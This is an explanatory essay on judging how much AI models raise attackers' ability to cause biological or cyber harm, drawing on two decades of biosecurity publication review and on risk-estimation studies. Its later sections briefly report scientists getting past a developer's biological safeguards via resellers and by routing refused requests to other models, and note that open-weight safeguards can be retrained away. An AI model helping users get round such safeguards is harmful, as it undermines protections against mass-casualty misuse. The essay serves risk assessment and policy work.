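# How to judge the marginal uplift an AI gives to would-be attackers: lessons from biosecurity review

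## What marginal uplift means and who judged it before AI

Marginal uplift is how much a given AI model increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with a stated baseline such as the same person with internet access but no AI. Developers try to estimate it before releasing a model, chiefly for biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The estimate helps them decide what safeguards the model needs, such as refusals, filters, account checks and protection against theft of the model's trained parameters.

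AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that in 2025 several companies released models with heightened safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices (people with little or no training in the relevant science) in developing biological weapons. This is a weak result, since it leaves open whether the help is real. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says the same international report found substantial uncertainty about the effect on real-world risk, given the practical barriers to making such weapons.

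Scientists and journal editors faced a similar problem with research papers about 25 years earlier. In July 2000, researchers in Australia who were looking for a way to control wild mice submitted a paper to the *Journal of Virology* about a mouse virus they had altered, which unexpectedly killed even vaccinated mice. The virus posed no danger to people, but it was related to smallpox, so a reviewer could fairly have asked how much the paper would improve someone's chances of defeating a human vaccine. According to the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), no reviewer or editor raised any concern about misuse. Critics objected after the paper came out in February 2001, and the editor-in-chief reviewed the decision and concluded that the journal had been right to publish. A developer with a finished model and a set of test results faces the same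 question of how much the model would improve an attacker's chances.

### Uplift, risk and the baseline

Suppose a town library is deciding whether to buy a handbook on picking locks. The police expect 100 burglaries a year in the town if the library doesn't buy the book and 102 if it does. The handbook stands in for the AI model or the paper.

| Term | Meaning | In the library's case |
|---|---|---|
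| Baseline | The situation with which a reviewer compares the model or paper | The town without the handbook, but with crowbars and free online videos |
| Marginal uplift | The increase in a person's ability to cause harm, over the baseline | The extra locks that one particular reader can open after borrowing the book |
| Marginal risk | The increase in expected harm, over the baseline, that comes from the release | 2 burglaries a year |
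| Absolute risk | The total expected harm, with no baseline subtracted | 102 burglaries a year |
| Counterfactual harm | Harm that would not have happened without the release | A burglary by a reader who would otherwise have stayed at home |

If H is the harm done in a year, marginal risk is E[H | release] − E[H | baseline], where E is the expected value. Absolute risk is E[H | release].

Uplift to a person becomes a risk to society only if someone wants to do harm and has the means to go through with it. A retired engineer who borrows the handbook out of curiosity may gain a lot of uplift and add nothing to the town's risk. Counterfactual harm is also narrower than misuse. A burglar who uses the book's method to pick a lock has misused it, but the theft is not counterfactual harm if he would otherwise have broken a window to get in. A log of misuse is therefore not enough to determine how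 much harm a release has added.

The baseline matters just as much. If a bookshop across the street already sells the handbook, the library's purchase adds almost nothing, but the town still expects 102 burglaries. Marginal risk can therefore be low while absolute risk is high, and the choice of baseline can determine the conclusion. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls comparison with a baseline generally sensible but warns that small increases can each go unnoticed and still accumulate.

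Writers on AI do not all use these terms the same way. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined the marginal risk of models whose trained parameters anyone can obtain as the extra risk from intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes uplift as an increase in an individual's knowledge or skills in biology. This is looser than an increase in the ability to cause harm, and the difference affects testing. Researchers can measure knowledge with a quiz, but a would-be attacker also needs a laboratory and materials. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from an association of AI developers, acknowledges that information alone may not get a person past those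 obstacles.

### The bodies that met the question first

The first systematic American attempt at an answer came after the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters, from a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Most people call its report the Fink report, after the committee's chairman, Gerald Fink, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0* explains. The committee studied the "dual use" dilemma, which is that the techniques biologists use to make vaccines and study disease are often the ones a weapons programme would want. It found that no national or international body had the authority or the responsibility to judge, before an experiment began, whether the risk of misuse outweighed the benefits. It therefore proposed review in stages, with local biosafety committees at the start, a national committee for the hard cases, journals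 at the end, and a new board to advise all of them. It also named the classes of experiment that should require a review.

The board the government created was the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Its members quickly saw that "dual use" described much of biology, so they defined a smaller class, dual-use research of concern (DURC), as legitimate life-science research whose results others could directly misapply to cause serious harm. In *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), the board insisted that scientists should still carry out most DURC and could responsibly communicate it. Its record on individual papers fits that view. In September 2005 it reviewed two manuscripts on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus and favoured open publication. In late 2011 it asked two teams working on bird flu to leave out experimental details,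 but it changed its mind a few months later. Looking back, the board, which had more practice than any other body in making such assessments, wrote that they "ultimately depend upon informed but subjective judgments".

The NSABB advises the health department and other federal agencies but does not make decisions for them. Its charter, which the health secretary signed in April 2024 and which appears on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, allows up to 25 voting members from fields that include microbiology, law enforcement and scientific publishing. The charter puts the board's yearly cost at $147,127 and its staff support at a fifth of one person's working year.

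Journal editors decide what their own journals publish. In February 2003, a group of editors from major life-science journals issued a joint statement on security, which the Fink committee welcomed. The committee wanted scientists and journals to govern publication voluntarily, and it opposed a new official category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology. It argued that vague restrictions would scare researchers away from biodefence, and it judged this a greater danger than an occasional harmful paper. But editors see the work late, when colleagues may already have heard the results at conferences. An author whom one editor turns away can also submit to another journal, and the committee counted well over 10,000 life-science journals worldwide.

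Funders can act earlier, before there is any result to publish. Since 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services has had a department-level review for proposals involving enhanced versions of pathogens with pandemic potential. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit by the agency that investigates federal spending for Congress, describes the procedure used across the department's agencies. Reviewers identify the risks of the pathogen and the experiment, then judge whether the proposed precautions are adequate, and an agency can refuse funding if they are not. GAO also found that the department does not always share key information about these reviews with the public, so outsiders can learn less from funders' judgements than from the NSABB's published ones. Funders' judgements also need some care as precedents for uplift, because their panels weigh laboratory accidents together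 with deliberate misuse, and only misuse bears on what an attacker gains.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, is changing this part of the system. It bars federal money for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in specified ways, and directs the funding agencies to set up a single independent body to review borderline proposals. The prohibition mostly excludes purely computational work, including developing software that designs new biological agents, but the policy covers plans to make such an agent in the laboratory.

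The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, took up the question in February 2012, when it convened a meeting in Geneva about the same bird flu papers. In 2022 it published general, nonbinding guidance on the risks of life-science research for governments, funders, publishers and laboratories.

### How far a model resembles a paper

The US government has already extended the question from papers to AI models. NIH asked an NSABB working group to consider identity checks on users, the terms on which developers should release models, and ways to test how well models assist with specific dual-use biology tasks.

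The comparison is natural because in both cases nearly everyone who wants the material wants it for legitimate work, and the few who don't are hard to identify. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that people had got round the biological safeguards on its models. The Congressional Research Service notes that these people were working scientists and that the company did not assert that they intended harm. So even deliberate evasion of safeguards is poor evidence of bad intent. The person who approves a release must judge it by its effect on a population of users who are mostly harmless and whom the approver almost never knows.

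A release can also be hard to undo. Nobody can recall the copies of a published paper or of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The model's developer can stop distributing new copies, but as Kapoor and colleagues point out, it cannot revoke existing ones, and users can share them with each other. Restricting who may download a model does not help much either, because the limits are hard to enforce. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of Meta's first LLaMA model in March 2023.

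Restraint by one party also has limited effect in both fields. The Fink committee observed that the mouse virus study came from outside the United States and could have appeared in an Australian or European journal whatever American editors did. AI developers can make a similar argument about their competitors.

The likeness between reviewing a paper and reviewing a model is limited because nobody can read everything that a model might answer. A paper is a fixed text, usually about one finding, so the NSABB could read the two bird flu manuscripts from beginning to end and argue over particular passages. A developer has to sample a model's behaviour with tests, and the dangerous answer may lie in an area that no one thought to test. The range of subjects makes testing harder still. A paper may help with one step towards a weapon, whereas the Frontier Model Forum lists several kinds of help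 for which developers should test the same model, from generating ideas to obtaining materials to deployment, and advises them to consider how these capabilities interact.

A model also answers follow-up questions, whereas the methods section of a paper is written for trained readers and gives them no further help when an experiment fails. Fixing a failed experiment depends largely on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. The scarcity of this knowledge has been one reason to think that publication adds less than it seems to. A model that can troubleshoot and explain things at a beginner's level might weaken that protection, though only experiments can show whether it does in practice. The judgement that "only an expert could use this" may therefore be sound for a paper but needs fresh evidence for a model.

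After release, a developer that hosts a model on its own computers can watch how people use it, tighten the safeguards, cut off a user or withdraw the model altogether, although withdrawal does not take back the answers the model has already given. A journal can do none of this with its readers. The developer of an open-weight model, however, has less control than a journal in at least one respect. The words of a paper stay as the editor approved them, but users can retrain an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so the version in circulation a year later may be more dangerous than the one the developer tested. The hosted and downloadable versions of the same system therefore need separate estimates of uplift.

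The last difference is that AI systems can carry out some work on their own, whereas a paper has no effect until somebody acts on it. The Congressional Research Service describes automated laboratories that run experiments with minimal or no active human participation, and the Frontier Model Forum accordingly includes autonomous biological research among the capabilities to test. This autonomy makes the definition of uplift harder to apply, because uplift compares what a person can do with the model to what the same person can do without it. As the model does more of the work, the person's skill matters less, and the comparison tends towards a measure of what the system can do when asked.

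AI companies have meanwhile begun to write capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' biological thresholds share a core criterion, which is whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. It also acknowledges that "significant" has no agreed meaning and that the right baseline is an open question. For more than twenty years, biosecurity reviewers have had to settle both points case by case. Which of their precedents, failures and criteria should shape the thresholds for AI?

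## How added harm is estimated

To decide whether a model's help is significant, a reviewer needs some estimate of the harm that the help would add. The usual method is to divide would-be attackers into classes, such as novices, trained biologists and state programmes, and to estimate three quantities for each class. N is the number of attempts in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm that a success does, in deaths or in money. Expected harm is the sum over all the classes:

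E[H] = Σ (N × p × h)

Marginal risk is this sum with the model minus the same sum without it:

ΔE[H] = Σ (N₁ × p₁ × h₁) − Σ (N₀ × p₀ × h₀)

The subscript 1 stands for the world with the model and 0 for the baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to compare AI companies' thresholds, although it adds up routes of attack rather than classes of attacker, as others do.

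Most testing of AI models concerns p. An attacker has to get through every stage, from planning to release, so p is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. This limits how much help with any single stage can raise p. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of producing a sound plan and a 1% chance of then completing the laboratory work. Perfect advice on planning could only double p, whereas perfect help in the laboratory could raise it a hundredfold. Anterola and colleagues think that the physical stages and those that depend on tacit knowledge are the current barriers to biological attacks, but that laboratory automation and biological design software are weakening them. They also point out that some stages can be passed by more than one route. The chance of passing such a stage is 1 − Π(1 − pᵣ), where pᵣ is the chance of succeeding by route r,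 so an estimate that considers only one route will be too low.

AI could also change N, the number of attempts. Someone who would have dismissed an attack as hopeless may try it, and someone who has failed may try again sooner. An uplift trial, which compares people who have an AI model with people who don't, can't detect this, because the researchers recruit the participants and set them the task. In cyberattacks the effect could be very large, since software that works on its own can launch far more attempts than its owner could.

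The harm from each success, h, rises if a model leads an attacker to a more dangerous weapon and falls if defenders use similar models to notice an attack and respond faster. A full estimate would include both effects, but estimates often omit the defensive one.

### Why a ratio is not enough

This table uses invented figures to compare a class of novices with a single trained attacker. In this example, AI triples the novices' chance of success and multiplies the trained attacker's by 1.4.

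| Class of attacker | Successes a year without AI | Successes a year with AI | Added successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10 attempts × 0.1% = 0.01 | 10 attempts × 0.3% = 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Trained attacker | 1 attempt × 5% = 0.05 | 1 attempt × 7% = 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Novices, if AI also doubles their attempts | 10 attempts × 0.1% = 0.01 | 20 attempts × 0.3% = 0.06 | 0.05 |

If AI multiplies the chance of success by r and changes nothing else, it adds N × p × (r − 1) successes, where N is the number of people trying and p is their chance of success without AI. The effect of a given r therefore depends on N and p. A threefold uplift for the novices adds the same number of successes as a 1.4-fold uplift for the trained attacker, because N × p is five times as large for the trained attacker. The harm from each success can also differ. If the trained attacker's weapon would kill ten times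 as many people, the 1.4-fold uplift adds ten times as many expected deaths as the threefold one.

In the last row, the novices' addition is two and a half times as large, but an experiment on novices would miss this increase because it would still find a threefold uplift.

### What the record of attackers can supply

The natural way to estimate N and p is from real attackers, but there have been very few. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons, which are not known to have killed anyone. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites an estimate that the sect spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI's suspect, Bruce Ivins, was an army biodefence scientist.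 *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* presents the views of life scientists in Switzerland, who counted the letters as the only large-scale misuse of research up to that time.

Training may well matter more than money, but two cases are weak evidence for that and far too few to fix a value for p. Even ten attempts with no successes would be statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. The public record also leaves out anyone who gave up early or whom the police stopped quietly.

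Lacking data, some researchers have reasoned from the structure of the problem. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) models an attack as a chain of independent steps. It assumes that powerful actors are rare, weak ones are common, and an actor's power determines the chance of passing each step. If an attack occurs in this model, a powerful actor is most likely to be responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source.

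In an invented example, 1,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing any step of an attack, and one strong actor has a 90% chance. If the attack has six steps, the expected number of successes is 0.001 for the weak actors combined and 0.53 for the strong actor. With three steps, the figures are 1 and 0.73. An AI system that carries out a step for its user in effect shortens the attack, so it can change which class of attacker is expected to succeed more often, as well as raise the total number of expected successes.

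Righetti's own estimate has the same feature. It covers attacks in which one to five people, not directed by a state or terrorist organisation, start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The AI scenario assumes a system that enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza in a laboratory, and gives competent help with planning. Righetti estimates that this would raise the number of people able to make such a virus from about 89,000 to 981,000, the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

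In this estimate, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try. Biology PhDs are the most likely to try, at about 0.3 per million a year with or without AI. The rate for other science graduates doubles with AI, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. Before allowing for arrests, the rounded inputs imply that PhDs make up about half of the capable people who try at baseline and about a tenth in the AI scenario.

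Righetti based these inputs on case studies, interviews, comparisons with other rare events and personal judgement. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work and gave their own figures. Their median estimates of the annual chance of an epidemic were 0.1% at baseline and 0.6% with AI. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewers had seen Righetti's analysis, so their estimates were not really independent.

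### What forecasters expect

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) ran a larger survey that asked about the result directly instead of the separate factors. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, they asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how that probability would change if AI models had reached various capabilities by early 2026.

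The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. In the influenza scenario, the median fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

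An increase from 0.3% to 1.5% in the annual chance of at least 100,000 deaths comes to at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. But this increase does not exactly measure the risk that AI adds. The experts' 0.3% forecast already included whatever AI they expected to exist by then, so it is not a baseline without AI. And experts who are told that AI has become good at virology may infer that other technologies have also advanced, and raise their forecasts partly for that reason.

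Most of the experts were also wrong about the timing. They expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. This error is a reason to trust their forecasts of AI progress less, but it doesn't show whether they were right about how such progress would affect the risk of an epidemic.

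*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey of 77 people about a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI models from mid-2025. All 77 forecast the results beforehand, and 65 answered a second survey after learning them. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the three core tasks. About 5% did, and there was no significant difference between novices with and without AI. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%. These errors are a problem for any method that relies on experts to estimate p, although the three groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them could be partly chance.

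After learning the trial's result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak of human origin in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimate includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Parry and colleagues also asked what the estimate would be if a repeat of the trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without. The median rose to 0.7%, about double the original forecast, although the success rate in this scenario was five times higher with AI. The smaller increase in risk makes sense if novices account for only part of the risk and laboratory skill is only one of the things that stop them.

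The forecasters behind these medians also disagreed widely. In the first round, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the trial's result and each other's answers. Some of the narrowing presumably reflects learning and some conformity, but the survey can't separate the two.

### Novices or trained scientists

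The trial and much of the forecasting concentrate on novices. The best public evidence on what trained people ask of a model comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes five cases involving working scientists. In each case, the people involved had got round the company's regional restrictions or otherwise hidden who they were.

In one case, a group of scientists used an AI platform to seek help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's classifier, an automatic filter on biological content, blocked the requests. The platform's operator then built a way to send refused requests to other companies' models. In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifier limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest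 models, and Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical.

The other three cases went largely unblocked. Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for a customer of an account reseller, on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. A researcher built a catalogue of venom compounds and software to optimise them, with the stated aim of finding new painkillers. Another redesigned toxins by computer for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports. Anthropic says its classifier behaved as intended in the venom and toxin cases, because the company had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons.

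A model may help a trained scientist more by saving time than by raising p. Someone who can already write a grant application doesn't need a model to succeed at it, but getting a draft in an hour leaves time for more projects. This would raise N, which tests of a model's knowledge do not measure. As the invented example above shows, a modest gain for trained people can matter as much as a large one for novices.

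The formula counts only attempts to cause harm, however, and none of this makes the five cases such attempts. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that Claude is bringing biological threats closer. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that nobody could tell from the published details whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. Secrecy can be a sign of one, he noted, but scientists in blocked countries may also hide just to get the best tools for their work. If the scientists described all five projects truthfully, the help was real but the marginal risk from misuse was zero.

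The cases undermine the practice of estimating uplift only for novices. A safeguard that Anthropic built around novices did little in three of the five cases, and the company now thinks it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose legitimacy it has checked. The cases don't show that novices are rare, though, because Anthropic picked these cases as notable examples, and a company that investigates networks of resellers and state institutions will mostly find professionals.

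### From threshold wording to expected harm

Companies define their capability thresholds in words, and their wording varies. Anterola and colleagues tried to put the thresholds on a common scale by estimating how much expected annual harm a model at each threshold would add. They managed this for cyberattacks, where there is at least some data on damage.

One method starts with an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides this total among ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing to the compromise of national infrastructure. For each kind, the added harm is the assumed number of extra attempts resulting from a public model, multiplied by a success rate and a cost.

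For ransomware attacks on large companies, for example, the calculation assumes a baseline of 50,000 attempts a year, to which AI adds 10%, or 5,000. If 60% of the added attempts succeed, at a cost of $4 million each, the added harm is $12 billion a year. The 60% is from a test in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, took over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 runs. The total for all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion.

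The calculation can then be run for different ways of releasing the same model:

| Release | Added harm a year, central estimate |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Checked users only | $0.32 billion |

To bring the added harm of public access below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of its level without them (1 ÷ 67.9). Anterola and colleagues use the $1 billion only as a rough marker, because they took it from California's AI safety law, SB 53, where it refers to the damage from a single incident. The result is still useful because it replaces a vague promise of strong safeguards with a quantity an auditor could try to measure.

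The inputs are mostly the researchers' own estimates, as they say repeatedly. They chose the ten baseline amounts to add up to $500 billion, and they have no measurements to support their figures for the effects of the different kinds of release. They also set the benefit to defenders at zero. If defensive AI cancelled three quarters of the added harm from the simpler attacks, the total added harm would fall to $30.7 billion.

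Some choices change the estimate even more. The simulated network gives a 60% success rate for the additional ransomware attacks, but Anterola and colleagues also calculated the rate by multiplying the chances of success at each phase of an attack, and got 8.4%. That lower rate would reduce the added harm from $12 billion to $1.7 billion. In the calculation, only the additional attackers use AI. If existing attackers used it too, and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, the same inputs would give an added harm of $32 billion from ransomware alone.

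The total is also hard to use for setting a threshold, because nearly three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, fraud and other simple attacks. A model that never completed the simulated network would still score about $49.9 billion, so the capability the threshold is meant to detect makes a fairly small difference to the estimate. The trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose is whether a model can complete the simulated attack at all, which does not depend on the dollar figures.

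They give no figure for biology because sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that N, p and h are all guesses, with no outcomes to correct them against. They also found no biological test that covers every stage of an attack, leaves room for higher scores and is widely accepted by researchers. They can only describe the threshold they would want. It would be based on expert estimates of uplift at the physical and tacit stages, with the uncertainty stated, and would not count further gains in written knowledge.

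### Whether the numbers are too soft to use

Righetti was willing to give numbers for biology, but Anterola and colleagues were not. It is fair to ask whether anyone should act on such numbers, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) concede that much of this doubt is justified in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They call estimates of AI risk highly unreliable and warn that a company that must meet a numerical limit has an incentive to produce a low estimate. American aviation regulators can ask for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours because engineers have long records of how parts fail. No similar records exist for terrorism. Righetti notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions.

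A company can't avoid the guesses by leaving them out. As Koessler and colleagues point out, any company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it states one. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at "significant help to novices" and interprets this as doubling their success rate. If novices make N attempts a year, each with probability p of success, doubling that rate adds N × p successes a year. At a success rate of 0.1%, the developer is tolerating an average of one extra success a century if there are ten attempts a year, and one a year if there are a thousand. The threshold's wording is the same in both cases, so the developer has assumed a value for N without disclosing it. If it stated the number, outsiders could at least challenge it.

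This is a good reason to make estimates, but a weaker reason to base release decisions on them. The 90% range for the chance of an epidemic in Righetti's AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 13% a year. If a regulator set the limit at 1%, a company could pass or fail depending on which experts it hired. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using estimates indirectly. Companies would first state how much risk is acceptable, use risk estimates to work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and then base their decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities.

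Comparisons of risk are more reliable than estimates of total risk. Righetti assumes that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people with or without AI. If the true figure were 250,000, expected deaths would fall tenfold in both scenarios, but the risk with AI would still be about seven times the baseline. Because an error that affects both scenarios equally cancels out, a developer can be more confident about which of two safeguards removes more risk than about how much risk remains. But to decide whether to release the model at all, the developer still has to judge whether the added deaths would be in the hundreds or the thousands.

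## The tests biosecurity boards wrote down

Biosecurity reviewers also had no reliable figures for expected harm, so they wrote their tests in words. In 2004 they listed the kinds of experiment that worried them. By 2012 they had added the conditions under which someone could misuse a result, which is much closer to the problem of marginal uplift.

### From a list to a definition

The Fink committee wanted experts to discuss seven classes of experiment before the work began or, failing that, before anyone published it in full. As the National Research Council sets them out, these are experiments that would:

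- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a disease agent resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make an agent more virulent, or a harmless one virulent
- make an agent spread more easily
- change the range of species that an agent infects
- help an agent escape diagnosis or detection
- make it possible to use an agent or toxin as a weapon

The committee meant the list to trigger the staged review it had proposed, not to ban any experiments. The list covered only microbes, and only experiments that were feasible at the time or soon would be. The committee expected the list would need to grow.

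A class describes what an experiment would achieve, not how much the result would help an attacker. For example, the committee placed the synthesis of smallpox virus in its weapons class. But many scientists saw no obvious advantage for a bioterrorist in a published paper on synthesising poliovirus, according to the National Research Council. The committee concluded that experts had to judge such papers case by case, and warned that expertise in one field might not be enough to judge results in another. A list of forbidden topics for an AI model would likewise not show how much a particular answer would help an attacker.

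In 2007, the NSABB started from the Fink classes but put a general definition above them. Its *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential* defines DURC as research that, on current understanding, "can be reasonably anticipated" to provide knowledge, products or technologies that others could "directly" misapply to threaten public health and safety, agriculture, plants, animals, the environment or materiel (equipment and supplies). The board meant threats to populations, not individuals.

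The phrase "reasonably anticipated" excludes remote possibilities. An imaginative reviewer could connect almost any biology to a weapon, so the board tied the judgement to what experts can foresee now. The phrase applies to what the research will provide. A reviewer must then show that others *could* misuse it, but not that anyone wants to. In terms of expected harm, the definition covers the chance of success and the damage, but not the number of attempts.

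The phrase "directly misapplied" excludes results that would become dangerous only after much more work. But an incomplete result is not necessarily safe. In a checklist for assessing research projects, the board told reviewers to consider whether an attacker would have to combine the result with other information and, if so, whether that information was already available.

The board admitted that applying the definition was subjective, so it reworked the Fink classes into seven categories of information, products and technologies that deserve special care. It added results that make a whole population more susceptible to disease, and results that create a new pathogen or bring back an extinct one. It dropped the word "weaponization" because scientists understood it differently. Research could fall into a category without being DURC. For example, information about how cancer drugs suppress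 the immune system fits the category on disrupting immunity, but the board thought it unlikely to be of concern. Research outside all seven categories could still meet the definition.

### The 2007 checklist for publication

After identifying research as DURC, reviewers still had to decide what to do with it. The board therefore wrote "Points to Consider", a checklist for authors, reviewers and editors, based on the principle that restrictions should be rare. University associations endorsed that principle in a letter published by the Association of American Universities (AAU, 2008).

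A reviewer using the checklist first describes the information and how novel it is, then looks for risks. Could somebody use the information directly against people, crops, animals or the environment? Does it reveal a weakness in public health defences? How soon could it be misused? The reviewer also considers whether the public might misunderstand the work or the press sensationalise it, though these harms are unrelated to what an attacker gains. If there is no risk, the review ends. Otherwise the reviewer lists the benefits to health, agriculture and other scientists, estimates when they would arrive, and weighs them against the risks.

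Novelty is the closest this checklist comes to a baseline, because information that is not new adds little to what an attacker already has. The checklist does not mention the attacker's skill, which appears only in the separate list for assessing research projects, along with physical resources and the state of countermeasures. A reviewer who used only the publication checklist could treat a result that needs only a kitchen the same as one that needs a specialist laboratory.

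### The four attributes of 2012

In November 2012, after its dispute over the bird flu papers, the NSABB named four attributes of bird flu research that might justify something other than ordinary publication. It said its recommendations also applied to other infectious agents.

| Attribute | When research has it | What a reviewer still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Serious added danger | It produces virus strains that spread more easily, cause worse disease or have comparable changes, with a risk of substantial harm to populations of mammals or other animals | What counts as "substantial", and whether results in laboratory animals hold for people |
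| Near-term harm | The harm could come at any time from now to the near future | How soon is "near-term" |
| Weak countermeasures | Defences are missing, scarce, not very effective or otherwise vulnerable | Whether the available defences could cope with a widespread emergency |
| Easy misuse | An attacker would need little or no additional information, and only readily accessible expertise, technology or materials | What is "readily accessible", given how fast technology spreads |

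Serious danger and weak countermeasures both increase the harm from a successful attack, and easy misuse increases the chance of success. As in 2007, the criteria leave out the number of people who might try.

The attributes also lack a proper baseline. Added danger is measured by comparing the altered virus with the original, not by comparing what an attacker could do before and after publication. Easy misuse depends on what an attacker would still need after reading the paper, not on how much the paper helped. A paper that repeats a dangerous method found in every textbook could have all four attributes, even though publishing it would add almost nothing to what an attacker could do. To notice this, a reviewer also has to consider novelty, and the board did say that reviewers should use the attributes together with its other tools.

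### The decision procedure step by step

Appendix B of the 2012 report turns the checklist into a procedure. The reviewer first works through the risk questions, which are much the same as in 2007, and then pauses. In some very rare cases, the board held, the risks are so great that no benefit could outweigh them, and the decision must be not to communicate the research. This could be so if the research gives people with bad intentions enough information to pose a threat that:

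- would cause substantial harm or have a severe impact
- would put large populations at risk
- requires little or no additional information
- has no countermeasures, or only inadequate ones
- requires only readily available materials
- requires only low levels of expertise or technology
- could become real immediately or in the near future

The natural reading is that all seven conditions must hold. They split the four attributes into smaller parts and make some of them stricter. For example, the populations must now be "large", and the expertise needed must be "low" rather than just readily accessible. A doctorate in microbiology might count as readily accessible expertise in some places, since thousands of people have one, but it is not a low level of expertise.

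The reviewer reaches the pause before considering the benefits, and this order matters. If the board had put the pause at the end, a reviewer already excited about a possible vaccine might have been slower to find that all seven conditions applied.

If they don't all apply, the reviewer goes on to the benefit questions and then uses "best professional judgment" to choose among the options. These cover three aspects of communication:

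- **Content.** The authors can publish the work as it is, add an explanation of its purpose and safety precautions, or remove some details.
- **Timing.** They can publish at once or wait until they have met an agreed condition.
- **Distribution.** They can publish to everyone or only to selected people who need to know.

The reviewer can also decide that the findings should not be communicated at all. The board acknowledged that nobody had yet built a system for sharing such findings only with selected people, so in practice the reviewer had fewer options.

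### What the board left open

The board did not decide whether research must have all four attributes before reviewers consider restricting it, which it called a "pivotal question". It said that research with only some of them might qualify for restrictions, perhaps milder ones, and that a single attribute could be decisive. For instance, if a virus were dangerous enough, how easily somebody could make it would matter less.

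This leaves room for two careful reviewers to agree about every fact in a paper and reach opposite decisions because they combine the attributes differently. Suppose that, for a borderline paper, a reviewer has a 70% chance of finding each attribute present, and that the four judgements are independent. If the rule requires all four attributes, the chance that the paper crosses the threshold is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If any one is enough, the chance is 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99%. The gap would be smaller in practice, because the board described the attributes as interrelated, so the judgements would not be independent.

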